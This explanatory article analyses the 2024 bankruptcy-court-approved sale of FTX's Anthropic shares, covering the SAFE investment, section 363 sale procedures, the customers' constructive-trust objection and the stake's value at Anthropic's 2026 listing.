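# The 2024 court-approved sale of FTX's Anthropic shares

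## How FTX came to own Anthropic shares, and why a court had to approve their sale

FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and kept digital currencies. Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang founded it in 2019, and it collapsed in November 2022 owing its customers billions of dollars that it did not have. The FTX group still owned a minority stake in Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. In February 2024 Judge John Dorsey of the US Bankruptcy Court in Delaware approved rules for selling that stake. The first sale under the rules, of 29,465,891 shares for about $884.1 million, closed on 8 April 2024, according to FTX's *Disclosure Statement for Debtors’ Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2024), in which the company's new managers explained their repayment plan to creditors.

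### A contract in 2021, shares in 2022

Anthropic's founders started the company at the beginning of 2021 and raised $124 million that May in its first large funding round, the Series A (Anthropic, 2021). FTX invested within the next five months. Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), the contract for the first sale, lists the documents that defined the seller's rights as an investor. The oldest are an "M-SAFE" and an M-SAFE purchase agreement, both dated 5 October 2021. Reuters' *Crypto exchange FTX to sell shares in AI startup Anthropic* puts the investment at $500 million, about four times the size of the Series A.

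A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, lets someone invest in a young company before its shares have a set price. The investor pays immediately but receives shares only later. When the company next sells shares at a fixed price, the contract converts into preferred stock, which usually ranks ahead of ordinary shares if the company is sold or wound up. Under the standard terms in *SAFEx* (2021), a template from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the conversion happens automatically at the first closing of the new round. The basic number of shares is the sum invested divided by the round's share price, so $1 million becomes 100,000 shares in a round priced at $10. Many SAFEs also give the investor a lower price through a discount or a cap on the company's valuation. The schedule lists only the M-SAFE's title and date, so it doesn't show which of these terms FTX had or what the "M" means.

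The parties amended the purchase agreement on 4 March 2022 and again on 27 April. Anthropic announced its next round, the Series B, on 29 April, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). The round raised $580 million, and Anthropic named Bankman-Fried as the lead investor. The shares that FTX sold in 2024 were Series B preferred stock, so the M-SAFE must have converted into that series. The amounts are also consistent with this. If the $580 million included FTX's $500 million, the five other named investors and any unnamed ones put in about $80 million.

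This explains why press reports disagree about when FTX invested. Reuters and The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* use 2021, the year of the contract. Other reports use April 2022, the date of the funding round in which the contract became shares. Either date is defensible. CryptoSlate's *FTX pauses sale of stake in AI firm Anthropic* gives November 2022, which is wrong because the contract was a year old by then and FTX was collapsing.

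"FTX's stake" is also shorthand, because the shares were held by Alameda Research Ventures LLC, a Delaware company later renamed Clifton Bay Investments LLC (Clifton Bay from here on). The old name came from Alameda Research, a trading firm that made investments for the whole group and was owned 90% by Bankman-Fried and 10% by Wang. FTX places Clifton Bay in the "Ventures Silo", a set of companies that had invested billions of dollars in more than 200 projects. Customers later argued that their stolen deposits had paid for the Anthropic shares, but their accounts were with the exchange, a different company in the same group. The shares carried no voting rights, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*.

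### From 13.56% to 7.84%

After the Series B the holding amounted to about 13.56% of Anthropic, but dilution had reduced it to 7.84% by January 2024, Techopedia reported. When a company issues new shares to new investors, existing investors keep their shares, but those shares become a smaller fraction of the total. Reuters attributes the drop to Anthropic's later fundraising, which included a $4 billion investment from Amazon. Clifton Bay had sold none of its shares, and in the purchase agreement it assured the buyers that it had not disposed of, converted, exchanged or redeemed any of the shares on offer.

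Anthropic's total number of shares grew by a factor of about 1.73 between the Series B and January 2024, assuming that a fixed number of shares fell from 13.56% to 7.84% of the total and that both percentages count shares in the same way. The smaller stake was still worth much more than the $500 million paid for it. That price implies a value of about $3.7 billion for the whole company, whereas at the $18 billion valuation that The Block cites for December 2023, 7.84% was worth about $1.4 billion.

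The number of Anthropic shares FTX held can be estimated from the sale price. FTX told creditors that the March 2024 price, $30.0045 a share, was "a premium of over 267%" on what it had originally paid. Read literally, this means FTX paid about $8.18 a share and held about 61 million shares. If FTX meant that the new price was 267% *of* the old one, it paid about $11.24 a share and held about 44.5 million. The second reading fits better with CryptoSlate's report that the sale price was based on a valuation of $18.4 billion. At $30.0045 a share, that valuation implies about 613 million Anthropic shares in total, so FTX's 7.84% stake would be about 48 million. The true premium was therefore probably nearer 167%.

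### The bankruptcy and the sale that stopped

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that almost a third of Alameda Research's assets were FTT, a token that FTX had created. The head of Binance, the largest crypto exchange, then said that his company would sell its FTT, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX could not pay them. Its new managers later calculated that its main exchange was about $9.2 billion short of what it owed.

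Those managers took over in the early hours of 11 November, when Bankman-Fried signed away his corporate powers to John J. Ray III, a restructuring executive who had overseen the liquidation of Enron. Ray appointed five independent directors and put most of the group's hundred or so companies, including Clifton Bay, into chapter 11. Under this part of US bankruptcy law, a company's management stays in charge, supervised by a court, while the company reorganises or sells what it owns. The companies in chapter 11 are called the debtors, and everything they hold for the benefit of their creditors is called the estate. From the day of the filing, the debtors had to account for the Anthropic shares as part of the estate.

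The debtors first tried to sell the shares in 2023. In June, Semafor's *FTX’s big AI bet could help bail out customers* reported that Perella Weinberg, the debtors' investment bank, was offering investors hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Anthropic stock. The bankers had not decided whether to sell everything or keep some in case AI valuations continued to rise. The debtors already had reason to regret one early sale. In March they had agreed to sell their interests in Mysten Labs, a crypto company, for about $96 million, and Semafor calculated that the tokens involved were worth $730 million by June. That figure probably overstates what the debtors gave up, because Semafor counted 800 million tokens, while FTX later gave the number as 367,751,203, and a lock-up of one to four years would have kept the debtors from selling them quickly. At the same price, the smaller number of tokens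 would still have been worth about $336 million, more than three times the sale price.

In June, Perella Weinberg told bidders it was pausing the Anthropic sale, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Said to Halt Sale of Stake in Buzzy AI Startup Anthropic* (2023). Potential buyers had by then spent several months studying private information about the company. No one gave a public reason for the pause, as CryptoSlate noted at the time. In 2024, CryptoPotato linked the pause to the bidders' lengthy review, but Bloomberg's sources had said only that the pause came after it. The bankers' doubts about selling too early are a likelier reason, though no one involved has confirmed this on the record.

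### What a section 363 sale requires

A company in chapter 11 bankruptcy needs a court's approval for some sales that a solvent company could make on its own. Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a debtor carry on its ordinary business without approval, but it may sell estate property outside the ordinary course only "after notice and a hearing". The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Delaware's bankruptcy judges, explained the distinction in *Roth American* (1992). To decide whether a deal is ordinary, judges ask whether companies in the same industry commonly make such deals, and whether a creditor of this particular debtor would have expected one. FTX's companies had often bought and sold investments before they failed, but selling a billion-dollar holding to pay creditors is hardly routine trading, and the debtors sought court approval for their larger investment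 sales.

The debtor starts by filing a motion, in which it describes the asset and the deal and argues for the sale. If it has no buyer yet, it can first ask the court to approve bidding rules and return later with a winning bidder. FTX did this with LedgerX, its regulated derivatives exchange. It filed the motion in December 2022, and the court approved the bidding rules in January 2023 and a $49.2 million sale in May.

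Creditors must then be notified of the proposed sale, normally at least 21 days in advance under the federal bankruptcy rules, though a judge can shorten that period for good cause. In the Anthropic case, the debtors asked for a shorter period, and the hearing on 22 February 2024 came 20 days after they filed the motion. Objections are normally due at least seven days before the date set for the sale or the hearing. The Block reported a deadline of 15 February, exactly seven days before the hearing. Parties other than lenders and customers can also object. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe proposed to sell its business, more than 30 states and the District of Columbia at first opposed the deal, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court in Missouri.

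At the hearing the debtor has to justify the sale. The Code sets no standard for this, so the courts created one, which requires the debtor to show a sound business purpose. The leading case, *Lionel* (1983), comes from the Second Circuit in New York, and its facts are close to FTX's. Lionel, a bankrupt toy company, wanted to sell its 82% shareholding in a healthy electronics manufacturer, mainly because its creditors' committee insisted on it. The appeals court refused to allow the sale. It told judges to consider factors including the asset's share of the estate, how the price compared with appraisals and, perhaps most importantly, whether the asset was gaining or losing value, since a loss of value is a reason to sell quickly. Anthropic's shares were gaining value, so the debtors needed some other reason for selling in 2024. It helped them that the Third Circuit had said in *Martin* (1996)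 that a judge should normally accept the seller's judgment where there is a legitimate business justification. Delaware courts also look for a fair price, adequate notice and good faith.

If satisfied, the judge enters an order approving the sale. The order normally takes effect after 14 days, which gives opponents time to seek a stay, but the judge can waive the wait.

Buyers want two further protections from that order. The first is a sale free and clear, which means that other people's claims on the asset do not follow it to its new owner. Section 363(f) allows this if any one of five conditions holds:

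- other applicable law permits a sale free of the claim;
- the claimant consents;
- the claim is a lien, and the price exceeds the value of all liens on the asset;
- the claim is in "bona fide dispute";
- a court could make the claimant accept money instead.

The Third Circuit has read the provision broadly. In *Trans World Airlines* (2003), it held that American Airlines had bought TWA's assets free even of employees' discrimination claims, because those claims arose from the business TWA was selling. People who lose a claim on an asset this way can usually pursue it against the sale proceeds. The Anthropic buyers got their shares free and clear of everything except securities-law limits and the transfer restrictions in Anthropic's shareholder agreements.

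Section 363(m) also protects buyers against appeals. If a higher court later overturns the approval, a buyer who purchased in good faith keeps the asset, unless the objector had won a stay before the sale closed. In *Abbotts Dairies* (1986), the Third Circuit required bankruptcy judges to make a finding of good faith when they approve a sale. The court was troubled by a deal in which the buyer had offered the seller's chief executive a lucrative job. A buyer lacks good faith if it commits fraud, colludes with the seller or other bidders, or tries to take grossly unfair advantage of rival bidders. Clifton Bay Investments agreed that any purchaser could ask for a finding of good faith if it supplied sworn statements to support it.

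The debtors had been through this procedure repeatedly by the time they returned to the Anthropic stake. Apart from LedgerX, most of their larger investment sales were private deals with a chosen buyer, each with its own motion. The dates and approximate prices below come from FTX.

| Asset | Motion filed | Court approval | Days | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital fund interests | 8 March 2023 | 28 March 2023 | 20 | $45 million |
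| Mysten Labs shares and token warrants | 22 March 2023 | 12 April 2023 | 21 | $96.3 million |
| SCHF Cayman fund interests | 8 June 2023 | 28 June 2023 | 20 | $19.6 million |
| IEX Group shares | 4 January 2024 | 29 January 2024 | 25 | $40 million |
| Dave Inc. convertible note | 4 January 2024 | 26 January 2024 | 22 | $71 million |
| Helix Nanotechnologies convertible note | 4 January 2024 | 26 January 2024 | 22 | $5 million |

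Three weeks is a long time to hold a price open in a fast-moving market, and selling a large holding to many buyers could require many motions. The debtors could already avoid these problems when selling minor investments. In February 2023 the court had approved standing procedures that let them sell such investments free and clear and report the sales each month. By May 2024 those sales had raised about $20.4 million. In their motion of 2 February 2024, the debtors asked for standing procedures for a single holding worth nearly seventy times that total.

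## What the debtors asked for, and their reasons

The debtors filed their motion on Friday, 2 February 2024. Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* and the crypto news site Unchained both put the filing on that Friday, though crypto.news' *FTX seeks expedited court approval to sell $1.4b Anthropic stake* gives the date as 3 February, a Saturday. A companion motion asked Judge Dorsey to shorten the notice period so that he could hear the request on 22 February, the next hearing date in the case. Creditors had until 15 February to object.

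crypto.news took the companion motion as a sign of urgency, but it shortened the usual notice period by only one day. Without that day, the debtors would have had to wait for a later hearing. They didn't sign a contract with any buyer until 22 March, seven weeks after they filed.

### Why sell, and why without separate motions

The debtors asked for permission to sell the shares and to skip the usual motion for each sale. They had to justify the two requests separately, because a judge could have agreed that the shares should be sold and still required a full motion for every deal, as in the Mysten Labs and IEX sales.

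The debtors called a sale "good and sound business", which is close to the wording of the legal test. Their main reason, as quoted in The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*, was that shares in young technology companies, especially AI companies, can be volatile. They added that "the value of the Anthropic Shares has changed significantly since the Petition Date" (the day of the bankruptcy filing). The value had risen, which is not in itself a reason to sell and, under *Lionel*, weighs against selling quickly. The debtors' argument therefore works only if the price could also fall quickly.

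In February 2024 nobody could rule that out, and outsiders disagreed about what Anthropic was worth. Unchained cited a valuation of $18.4 billion, reported in December, while Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* cited a New York Times report of $15 billion. FTX's 7.84% stake was worth about $1.44 billion at the higher valuation and $1.18 billion at the lower.

Unchained gives another reason for selling, which was to avoid further dilution if Anthropic raised more money. This is a weak argument, because dilution costs existing shareholders money only when the company sells new shares for less than they are worth. If a company worth $18 billion sells $2 billion of new shares at a fair price, a 7.84% stake falls to about 7.06%, but the new cash raises the company's value to $20 billion, so the stake is still worth $1.41 billion. FTX's percentage had fallen by two-fifths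 since 2022, while the value of its holding nearly tripled.

The debtors wanted standing procedures so that they could sell quickly. They told the court that they might have very little time to act "when the value of and demand for the Anthropic Shares is high", and that separate motions, each with its own notice period, "would not be practicable". Blockworks reported that, because they held so many shares, the debtors also wanted to be free to split up the stake and vary the timing and method of each sale. Few investors can spend more than a billion dollars on a minority stake in a private company, so the debtors had to expect several buyers and perhaps several rounds of sales.

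The debtors also wanted to time their sales around Anthropic's own fundraising. CoinDesk's *FTX Seeks to Sell 8% Stake in Anthropic for Sake of 'Shareholders'* (2024) quotes the motion on the need to "coordinate the most optimal and appropriate time" for a sale with those efforts. A funding round can help an outside seller because new investors study the company and agree on a share price, and some get fewer shares than they wanted. It can also hurt the seller because a large block of existing shares competes with the new ones for the same investors' money.

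The timing of the motion fits this aim. Anthropic restated its charter on 29 January 2024 and its main agreements with investors on 30 January, according to the list of documents in Clifton Bay Investments' contract for the first sale. Start-ups usually restate these documents when they issue a new class of preferred shares, so the debtors probably filed within days of a new funding round.

In the passages quoted from the motion, the debtors ask for the power to sell quickly once they judge the moment right, which also left them free to wait. Unchained wrote, less cautiously, that FTX wanted to sell "as quickly as possible".

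### From bid to closing

The debtors proposed selling the shares either privately, by negotiating with buyers of their choice, or at auction, by inviting competing bids. Unchained reported that only qualified bidders could take part in either process. The contract for the first sale refers to a questionnaire, set out in the procedures, that every buyer had to complete truthfully.

The debtors blacked out one number in the public version of the motion, the "Reference Price", which The Block described as the price they were seeking. They argued that publishing it could harm their goal of "obtaining higher and better offers". A bidder prepared to pay $32 a share, for example, would have little reason to offer it after learning that the seller would accept $28. The disagreement over Anthropic's valuation made this more of a concern, since bidders had no settled market price to go by. The debtors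 filed the first contract in court with each buyer's price in it, so only the Reference Price stayed secret, although Unchained had inferred that the public would never learn what the shares sold for.

That contract sets out the later steps. Within two business days of signing a deal, the debtors had to file a sale notice disclosing its terms. Creditors then had a short period to object, and no sale could close until the judge issued a sale order. The procedures made the court's work on each deal lighter, because the order approving them came with a template for the later sale orders. The judge would not have to reconsider whether selling Anthropic shares was a good idea.

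In large bankruptcies, a debtor often has to consult the official committee representing creditors without collateral before it accepts a bid. The contract gives no committee a role, but the debtors may still have had to consult one, because such a duty would normally be in the court's order rather than in an agreement with buyers.

The procedures probably saved at least a week on the first deal. Clifton Bay signed it on 22 March, and the debtors filed it the same day. The deadline for objections was 1 April, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, and the sale closed on 8 April. The contract set each closing for the second business day after the last condition was met. If the parties kept to that, the judge had signed the sale order by 4 April, at most 13 days after the filing. FTX's earlier investment sales had taken 20 to 25 days from motion to approval. The judge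 must also have waived the usual 14-day delay before a sale order takes effect, since the sale closed a week after the objection deadline.

### When a better offer arrived

After signing a contract with a buyer, Clifton Bay could keep looking for better offers until the judge entered the sale order. If it signed another deal that disposed of all the shares covered by the first contract, the first contract ended automatically.

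Section 4.2(b) of the contract, which covered smaller offers, let a new buyer join on the same terms at any time before the sale order. If the newcomer offered more per share than some existing buyers were paying, Clifton Bay could make room by cutting those buyers' allotments. It had to start with the buyers paying the lowest price, cutting in proportion to their holdings, and then move to those paying the next-lowest price. It could not cut the allotment of anyone paying more than the newcomer. Clifton Bay had to warn affected buyers in writing, and they could raise their price until the newcomer signed.

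Suppose a new buyer had offered $31 a share for 1 million shares. The existing buyers had agreed to take 29,465,891 shares, all at $30.0045. Because they were all paying the same price, each would lose the same fraction of its allotment:

1,000,000 ÷ 29,465,891 ≈ 3.4%

A buyer with 500,000 shares would lose about 17,000 of them. The estate would collect an extra $0.9955 on each of the million shares, or $995,500 in total.

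A buyer could try to avoid the cut by raising its price by one cent per share. Cuts start at the lowest price, so the other buyers would be cut first, and they held more than enough shares to absorb the whole million. The increase would cost the buyer with 500,000 shares $5,000. But if every buyer added a cent, their prices would again be equal and the cut would fall on all of them. To be certain of keeping its full allotment, a buyer had to offer more than $31 per share. If every buyer had done so, the estate would have gained more than $29.3 million.

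Clifton Bay could have sold shares to the newcomer without cutting the existing buyers' allocations. The whole holding was 44,539,240 shares, according to *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment in history", 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. (That count confirms that the premium over FTX's purchase price was about 167%, not 267%.) About 15 million shares were outside the first deal, and selling the newcomer a million of those would have brought in the full $31 million on top of the original sales. Cutting the existing buyers' allocations would have made sense only if the debtors thought a share they kept was worth more than $30.0045.

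The other terms also favoured the seller. Clifton Bay could cancel the deal if its directors decided that going ahead might conflict with their duties. A buyer could leave on its own only if its purchase had not closed by 20 July 2024. The contract also had no break-up fee, the payment that a first bidder in a bankruptcy sale often receives if someone outbids it. Terms like these can discourage bidders, who spend money on lawyers and research for a deal they may lose. They also gave anyone who thought $30.0045 was too low about two weeks to offer more. Apparently nobody did, because the first sale closed for the number of shares and total price in the signed contract.

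### The 2026 listing and the cost of selling early

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Three days earlier, The New York Times published an interview with Bankman-Fried, who is serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that he expressed frustration over the sale and criticised the administrators who took control of FTX.

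The sums are very large, but press estimates of them differ widely. The most reliable estimate multiplies the number of shares FTX sold by their market price. Anthropic offered its shares to the public at $83. They opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

Anthropic appears to have split each of its shares into ten since 2024, which would turn FTX's 44.5 million shares into about 445 million without changing their total value. The evidence for the split is indirect. Before the listing, when Anthropic expected to charge between $70 and $78 a share, Huxiu valued FTX's old holding at more than $30 billion. At those prices, 445 million shares would be worth $31 billion to $35 billion, while 44.5 million would be worth only $3.1 billion to $3.5 billion.

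Anthropic's growth also suggests a stock split. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) puts the company's value at about seventy times the $18.4 billion of early 2024, yet the share price had only about tripled. The number of shares must therefore have grown more than twentyfold. Without a split, the people who owned all of Anthropic in early 2024 would have been left with less than 5% of it.

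| Method | Calculation | Value of FTX's former stake |
|---|---|---|
| Shares × offer price | 445.4 million × $83 | $37.0 billion |
| Shares × opening price | 445.4 million × $111.50 | $49.7 billion |
| Shares × first-day close | 445.4 million × $97.17 | $43.3 billion |
| 2024 percentage × company value at the close | 7.84% × $1.3 trillion | $101.9 billion |

At the first-day close, the shares were worth about 32 times the $1.34 billion that the debtors received for them.

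The last row of the table is wrong because FTX's percentage would have kept shrinking as Anthropic issued new shares. Using the share count behind the $1.3 trillion figure, 445 million shares are about 3.3% of the company. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) applied the percentage method to a hypothetical company value of $1.5 trillion, but warned that the result left out later dilution.

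Counting shares also avoids a disagreement about the company's size. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) put its value at more than $2 trillion at the opening price. That implies about 18 billion shares, while $1.3 trillion at the close implies about 13 billion. The higher count probably includes employees' options and other rights to future shares.

The estate could not have collected even $43.3 billion that day. Investors who own shares before a listing usually have to agree not to sell for several months. A block that large would also have been hard to sell, since it is more than half of the record $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in the offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

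If 7.84% of Anthropic sold for $1.34 billion in 2024, the whole company was worth about $17 billion, which is between the $15 billion and $18.4 billion valuations reported at the time. No higher bid displaced the first buyers. This evidence doesn't support Grigera Naón's claim that the 2024 buyers got their shares at "firesale prices".

The best defence of the sale is that FTX owed money to its creditors, most of whom were customers who had never chosen to invest in a private AI company. A creditor with a fixed claim gains nothing from a rising share price once the debt is covered, but may lose money if the price falls before then. Owners, such as Bankman-Fried, who had owned 90% of Alameda Research, receive only what remains after creditors are paid, so they have the most to gain from waiting and little left to lose. At the February hearing, the debtors' lawyer, Andrew Dietderich, presented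 the sale as ordinary liquidation rather than a judgment about AI, saying the debtors were selling the shares "as we are selling everything and putting the money in the bank".

This defence is weaker for customers who held cryptocurrency. The debtors planned to repay them at November 2022 prices, and crypto prices had risen sharply since. Blockworks noted that some users had already asked the court to reject that plan. For them, repayment "in full" fell well short of what they had lost, and a larger estate would have meant more money for them to seek.

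The need for cash is harder to judge. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Dietderich told the court the estate already had about $6.4 billion, and that company officials expected to repay creditors in full. But $6.4 billion was less than the $9.2 billion shortfall at the main exchange alone, and Blockworks reported that the forecast of full repayment relied partly on the Anthropic sale. The debtors clearly had to sell most of what they owned.

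It is less clear that the debtors had to sell every Anthropic share. They had asked for permission to sell in portions at different times, and in 2023 their own bankers had considered keeping some of the stake. Holding back a tenth would have reduced the estate's cash in 2024 by about $134 million, or 2%. At the first-day close, that tenth would have been worth $4.3 billion, more than three times what the debtors received for the whole stake. Nobody could have known this in 2024, and the shares might have become worthless. The estate could have absorbed that loss, but the debtors would have been risking other people's money for more than two years, with no agreement on who would receive any gains.

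## The customers' claim to own the shares, and the order

Some FTX customers opposed the sale, arguing that the shares did not belong to FTX. Their lawyer was David Adler of McCarter & English. According to the firm's *FTX can cash out 500m investment in AI biz*, he represented four former customers of FTX Trading Ltd., the company that ran the main exchange. Neither Reuters nor The Block mentions any other opponent at the hearing.

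Reuters reports the core of their case, which was that FTX had bought the shares with money embezzled from customers' deposits. The full argument has four steps:

1. FTX's managers stole money that customers had deposited.
2. They spent some of that money on the Anthropic shares.
3. A court can treat property bought with stolen money as belonging to the victims. Lawyers call this remedy a constructive trust.
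4. Property that belongs to the victims is not part of the estate, so the debtors cannot sell it to pay creditors in general.

If the customers owned the shares, they would receive them and the gain on them, which eventually came to about $840 million for the debtors, instead of sharing any shortage with the other creditors.

### Did stolen deposits pay for the shares?

A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and the objectors relied on evidence from that trial, according to CryptoSlate's *FTX secures court approval to sell 8% Anthropic stake*.

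Showing where the stolen money went was harder. The American Bankruptcy Institute said prosecutors used bank data and insiders' testimony to follow about $8 billion of customers' money into start-ups and other investments. Jurors saw a diagram of more than $1 billion moving from customers to an account owned by Bankman-Fried's hedge fund, then into shares of Genesis Digital. DailyCoin's *FTX Petitions to Dump 8% Stake in OpenAI Rival Anthropic* reported that the trial had shown the Anthropic money also came from deposits. That report is weak support for a claim to a billion-dollar asset. A court would want bank records for the Anthropic payment itself, like those prosecutors had produced for Genesis Digital.

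The payment date would also matter, because the mix of money in FTX's accounts could have changed a great deal between the 2021 contract and the 2022 funding round.

The shares also belonged to Clifton Bay, while customers had made their deposits with the exchange. This alone would not have defeated the claim, because a constructive trust can generally follow stolen money to whoever receives it, unless the recipient gave something of value for it in good faith. Clifton Bay would have struggled to show good faith, since the people who ran it were accused of the theft.

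### From theft to ownership

Under section 541(d) of the Bankruptcy Code, when a debtor holds property for someone else, the estate receives the debtor's legal title, meaning its name on the register, but not the other person's right to benefit from the property. The Third Circuit confirmed in *City of Farrell v. Sharon Steel Corp* (1994) that this rule covers constructive trusts as well as trusts that people set up deliberately.

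The case concerned a steelmaker that had withheld city income tax from its workers' wages and then filed for bankruptcy without handing over about $48,900 of it. Two lower courts had ruled against the city, partly because the company had mixed the tax with its other money. The Third Circuit reversed, reasoning that mixing the money did not prevent a trust from arising, since otherwise a company could escape the duty by failing to keep the money separate.

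But the city had not yet won, because a claimant must prove under state law that a trust exists and then, under federal law, identify the trust's money among the debtor's other assets. The lower courts had made no findings on the second point, so the judges sent the case back.

When an account mixes trust money with the account holder's own, courts often presume that the holder spends its own money first. If the balance later falls below the amount held in trust, the claim shrinks to the lowest balance reached, and new deposits do not restore it. The presumption helps victims who want what remains in the account but can hurt those who want something the holder bought.

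Suppose Alameda's account held $300 million of its own money and $700 million of customers' money when it paid $500 million for the Anthropic shares. Under the presumption, the first $300 million of the price came from Alameda's money and the other $200 million from the customers' money, so the customers could claim two-fifths of the shares. If Alameda had held $500 million of its own, they could claim none. To claim the whole stake on this approach, they would have to show that the account contained only stolen money.

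*Sharon Steel* supports the FTX customers' legal theory, but the judges relaxed the usual tracing rules because the case was about taxes, relying on remarks made in Congress about tax authorities. Soon afterwards, a Pennsylvania bankruptcy court observed in *Sacred Heart Hospital* that such claims had succeeded only where a government body was enforcing a trust created by statute. Private victims of a fraud would probably have faced the usual, stricter rules.

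The claim also raised a question of fairness, because Bankman-Fried had stolen from customers in general and four of them had no obvious right to the shares ahead of the rest. If all the exchange's customers had owned the shares together, the $1.34 billion would have covered about 15% of the exchange's $9.2 billion shortfall, at the expense of the group's other creditors, such as lenders and suppliers.

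### Selling first and deciding ownership later

Section 363 lets a debtor sell property of the estate. If the customers were right, the beneficial interest in the shares had never entered the estate, and the judge had no power under that section to sell it. On that view, the court had to settle ownership before a sale. The debtors could answer that they at least held legal title, and that the customers' claim was the kind of disputed interest that a free-and-clear sale can move from the asset to the proceeds. The court could then approve the sale first and settle ownership afterwards.

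Settling ownership first would have taken much longer than the 20 days between the motion and the hearing, because the bankruptcy rules normally require a separate lawsuit for a dispute over property. *FTX Customers Sue Over Digital Asset Ownership In Ch. 11* (Lever, 2024) reported that other customers filed such a lawsuit on 1 February, the day before the debtors filed the Anthropic motion. They wanted a ruling on whether customers or the exchange owned the digital assets in customer accounts.

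The debtors had their own reasons to avoid a broad ruling. They were suing to recover, for the estate, money that FTX had paid out before it collapsed. A debtor generally cannot recover a payment on the ground that it favoured one creditor if the money belonged to someone else. The Supreme Court held this in *Begier* (1990), the main precedent behind *Sharon Steel*. On 12 February 2024 the debtors were defending one of these suits, for $157.3 million, by arguing that it was too early to decide who had owned the withdrawn assets, according to Law360's *FTX Trading Ltd* case page. Law360 also reported that on 29 February people connected with the stock-trading platform Embed used the customers' argument against the debtors, saying that FTX could not take back $240 million spent on acquiring Embed because it had stolen the money from its customers.

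A win for Adler's four clients would have strengthened defences like these. The clients faced an expensive tracing exercise with an uncertain result, so both sides had good reason to leave the question open.

### The hearing and the compromise

At the hearing on 22 February, Adler questioned whether the order would preserve the clients' rights. Andrew Dietderich replied for the debtors that Anthropic was no different from anything else they were selling, since all the proceeds were "going into blended unsegregated accounts". He added that the debtors already intended to use the money to repay customers. With $6.4 billion in cash, they could also pay any group that later convinced a court it had owned the shares.

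The figure supports him on that point. The debtors had more than four times as much cash as they could expect for the whole stake, so they could probably have paid a successful claimant, as long as they kept enough back until the dispute ended. But his answer holds only if cash was as good as shares, and an owner who expected Anthropic to grow might have preferred to keep the shares.

The customers already had to trace their deposits through FTX's old accounts to the shares. The blended accounts might also have forced them to trace the sale money through a pool used by about a hundred companies. The two sides solved this by adding language to the order. According to McCarter & English, any property interest in the proceeds would attach to a debtor's interest in the master account that all the debtors shared.

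That debtor was presumably Clifton Bay, as the seller. The first sale brought in $884.1 million, which would have increased Clifton Bay's interest in the master account by that amount. Any right the customers had held in those shares would then apply to that interest, so it no longer mattered that the cash was mixed with other money.

After that change, the customers dropped their opposition, and Judge Dorsey called the revised order "appropriate". Because these four customers consented, the court did not have to decide, as to them, whether it could sell property while its ownership was in dispute. Other customers had received notice and stayed silent, which many courts treat as consent.

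The customers kept the right to argue later that the proceeds were theirs. They still had to prove that there had been a theft, prove that a trust existed, and trace the money into the shares. The debtors conceded none of these points. The customers did not get a separate account for the proceeds or any special say over the buyers, the price or the timing. Like other creditors, they could object to a particular deal during the short notice period.

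The customers' greatest financial loss came from losing control over when the shares were sold. After the sale, their claim was limited to the proceeds, so even a complete victory in court would not have given them any of the later rise in Anthropic's value.

### When the order took effect

Dorsey announced his approval at the hearing on 22 February 2024, the date used in press reports. The court entered the written order on its docket on 29 February, the date used in the contract that Clifton Bay Investments signed with the first buyers. The lawyers probably needed some of that week to finish the new wording.

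The time to appeal runs from the later date. The normal deadline, 14 days after entry, was 14 March, so it had passed when Clifton Bay signed the contract on 22 March.

According to the contract, the order approved the sale procedures and gave advance approval for the free-and-clear sale of some or all of the shares under them. The customers' claim to own the shares therefore no longer prevented individual sales.

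This mattered to the buyers because the contract gave them little protection. Clifton Bay promised that it owned "all right, title and interest" in the shares, subject to the permitted restrictions. But the promise expired when the sales closed, and a buyer could not sue Clifton Bay for breaking it after that. If a customer had later claimed to own the shares, the buyer would have had to rely on the court's orders. The contract therefore required the sale order to include a finding that no buyer was a successor to Clifton Bay, which made it harder for anyone with a grievance against Clifton Bay to pursue the buyers.

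### What became of the claim

The claim to the proceeds was worth most if the estate ran short of money, because owners would then be paid before ordinary creditors. A shortfall was still possible in early 2024. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) quotes Dietderich calling full repayment not a "guarantee" but an "objective within reach". If the estate did repay everyone, winning the ownership dispute would mainly have given the customers a share of the profit on the Anthropic shares.

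Customers continued to make similar arguments about other property. In June 2024 the debtors asked a federal court in New York for assets the government had seized from Bankman-Fried, including aeroplanes and Robinhood shares, and claimed a "superior right" to them. CryptoSlate reported that a group of customers filed a rival petition.

In the bankruptcy, a collective settlement superseded the four customers' claim. The debtors had announced a proposed settlement of "customer property disputes" in October 2023, four months before the Anthropic hearing, and they included it in their repayment plan. Every class of creditors and investors entitled to vote accepted the plan, and Dorsey confirmed it on 8 October 2024 in the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order* of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware.

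The settlement covered each part of the customers' argument. It resolved all claims over the misuse and mixing of customer deposits, and over "the tracing of assets of individual Debtors to particular sources of funding". It also provided that everything the debtors had listed as their assets belonged to their estates. A bankrupt company has to list its investments, so this would have included the Anthropic stake. The plan combined most of the debtors into a single pool for paying creditors. If Clifton Bay was among them, as seems likely, it no longer had a separate interest in the master account for the four customers to claim.

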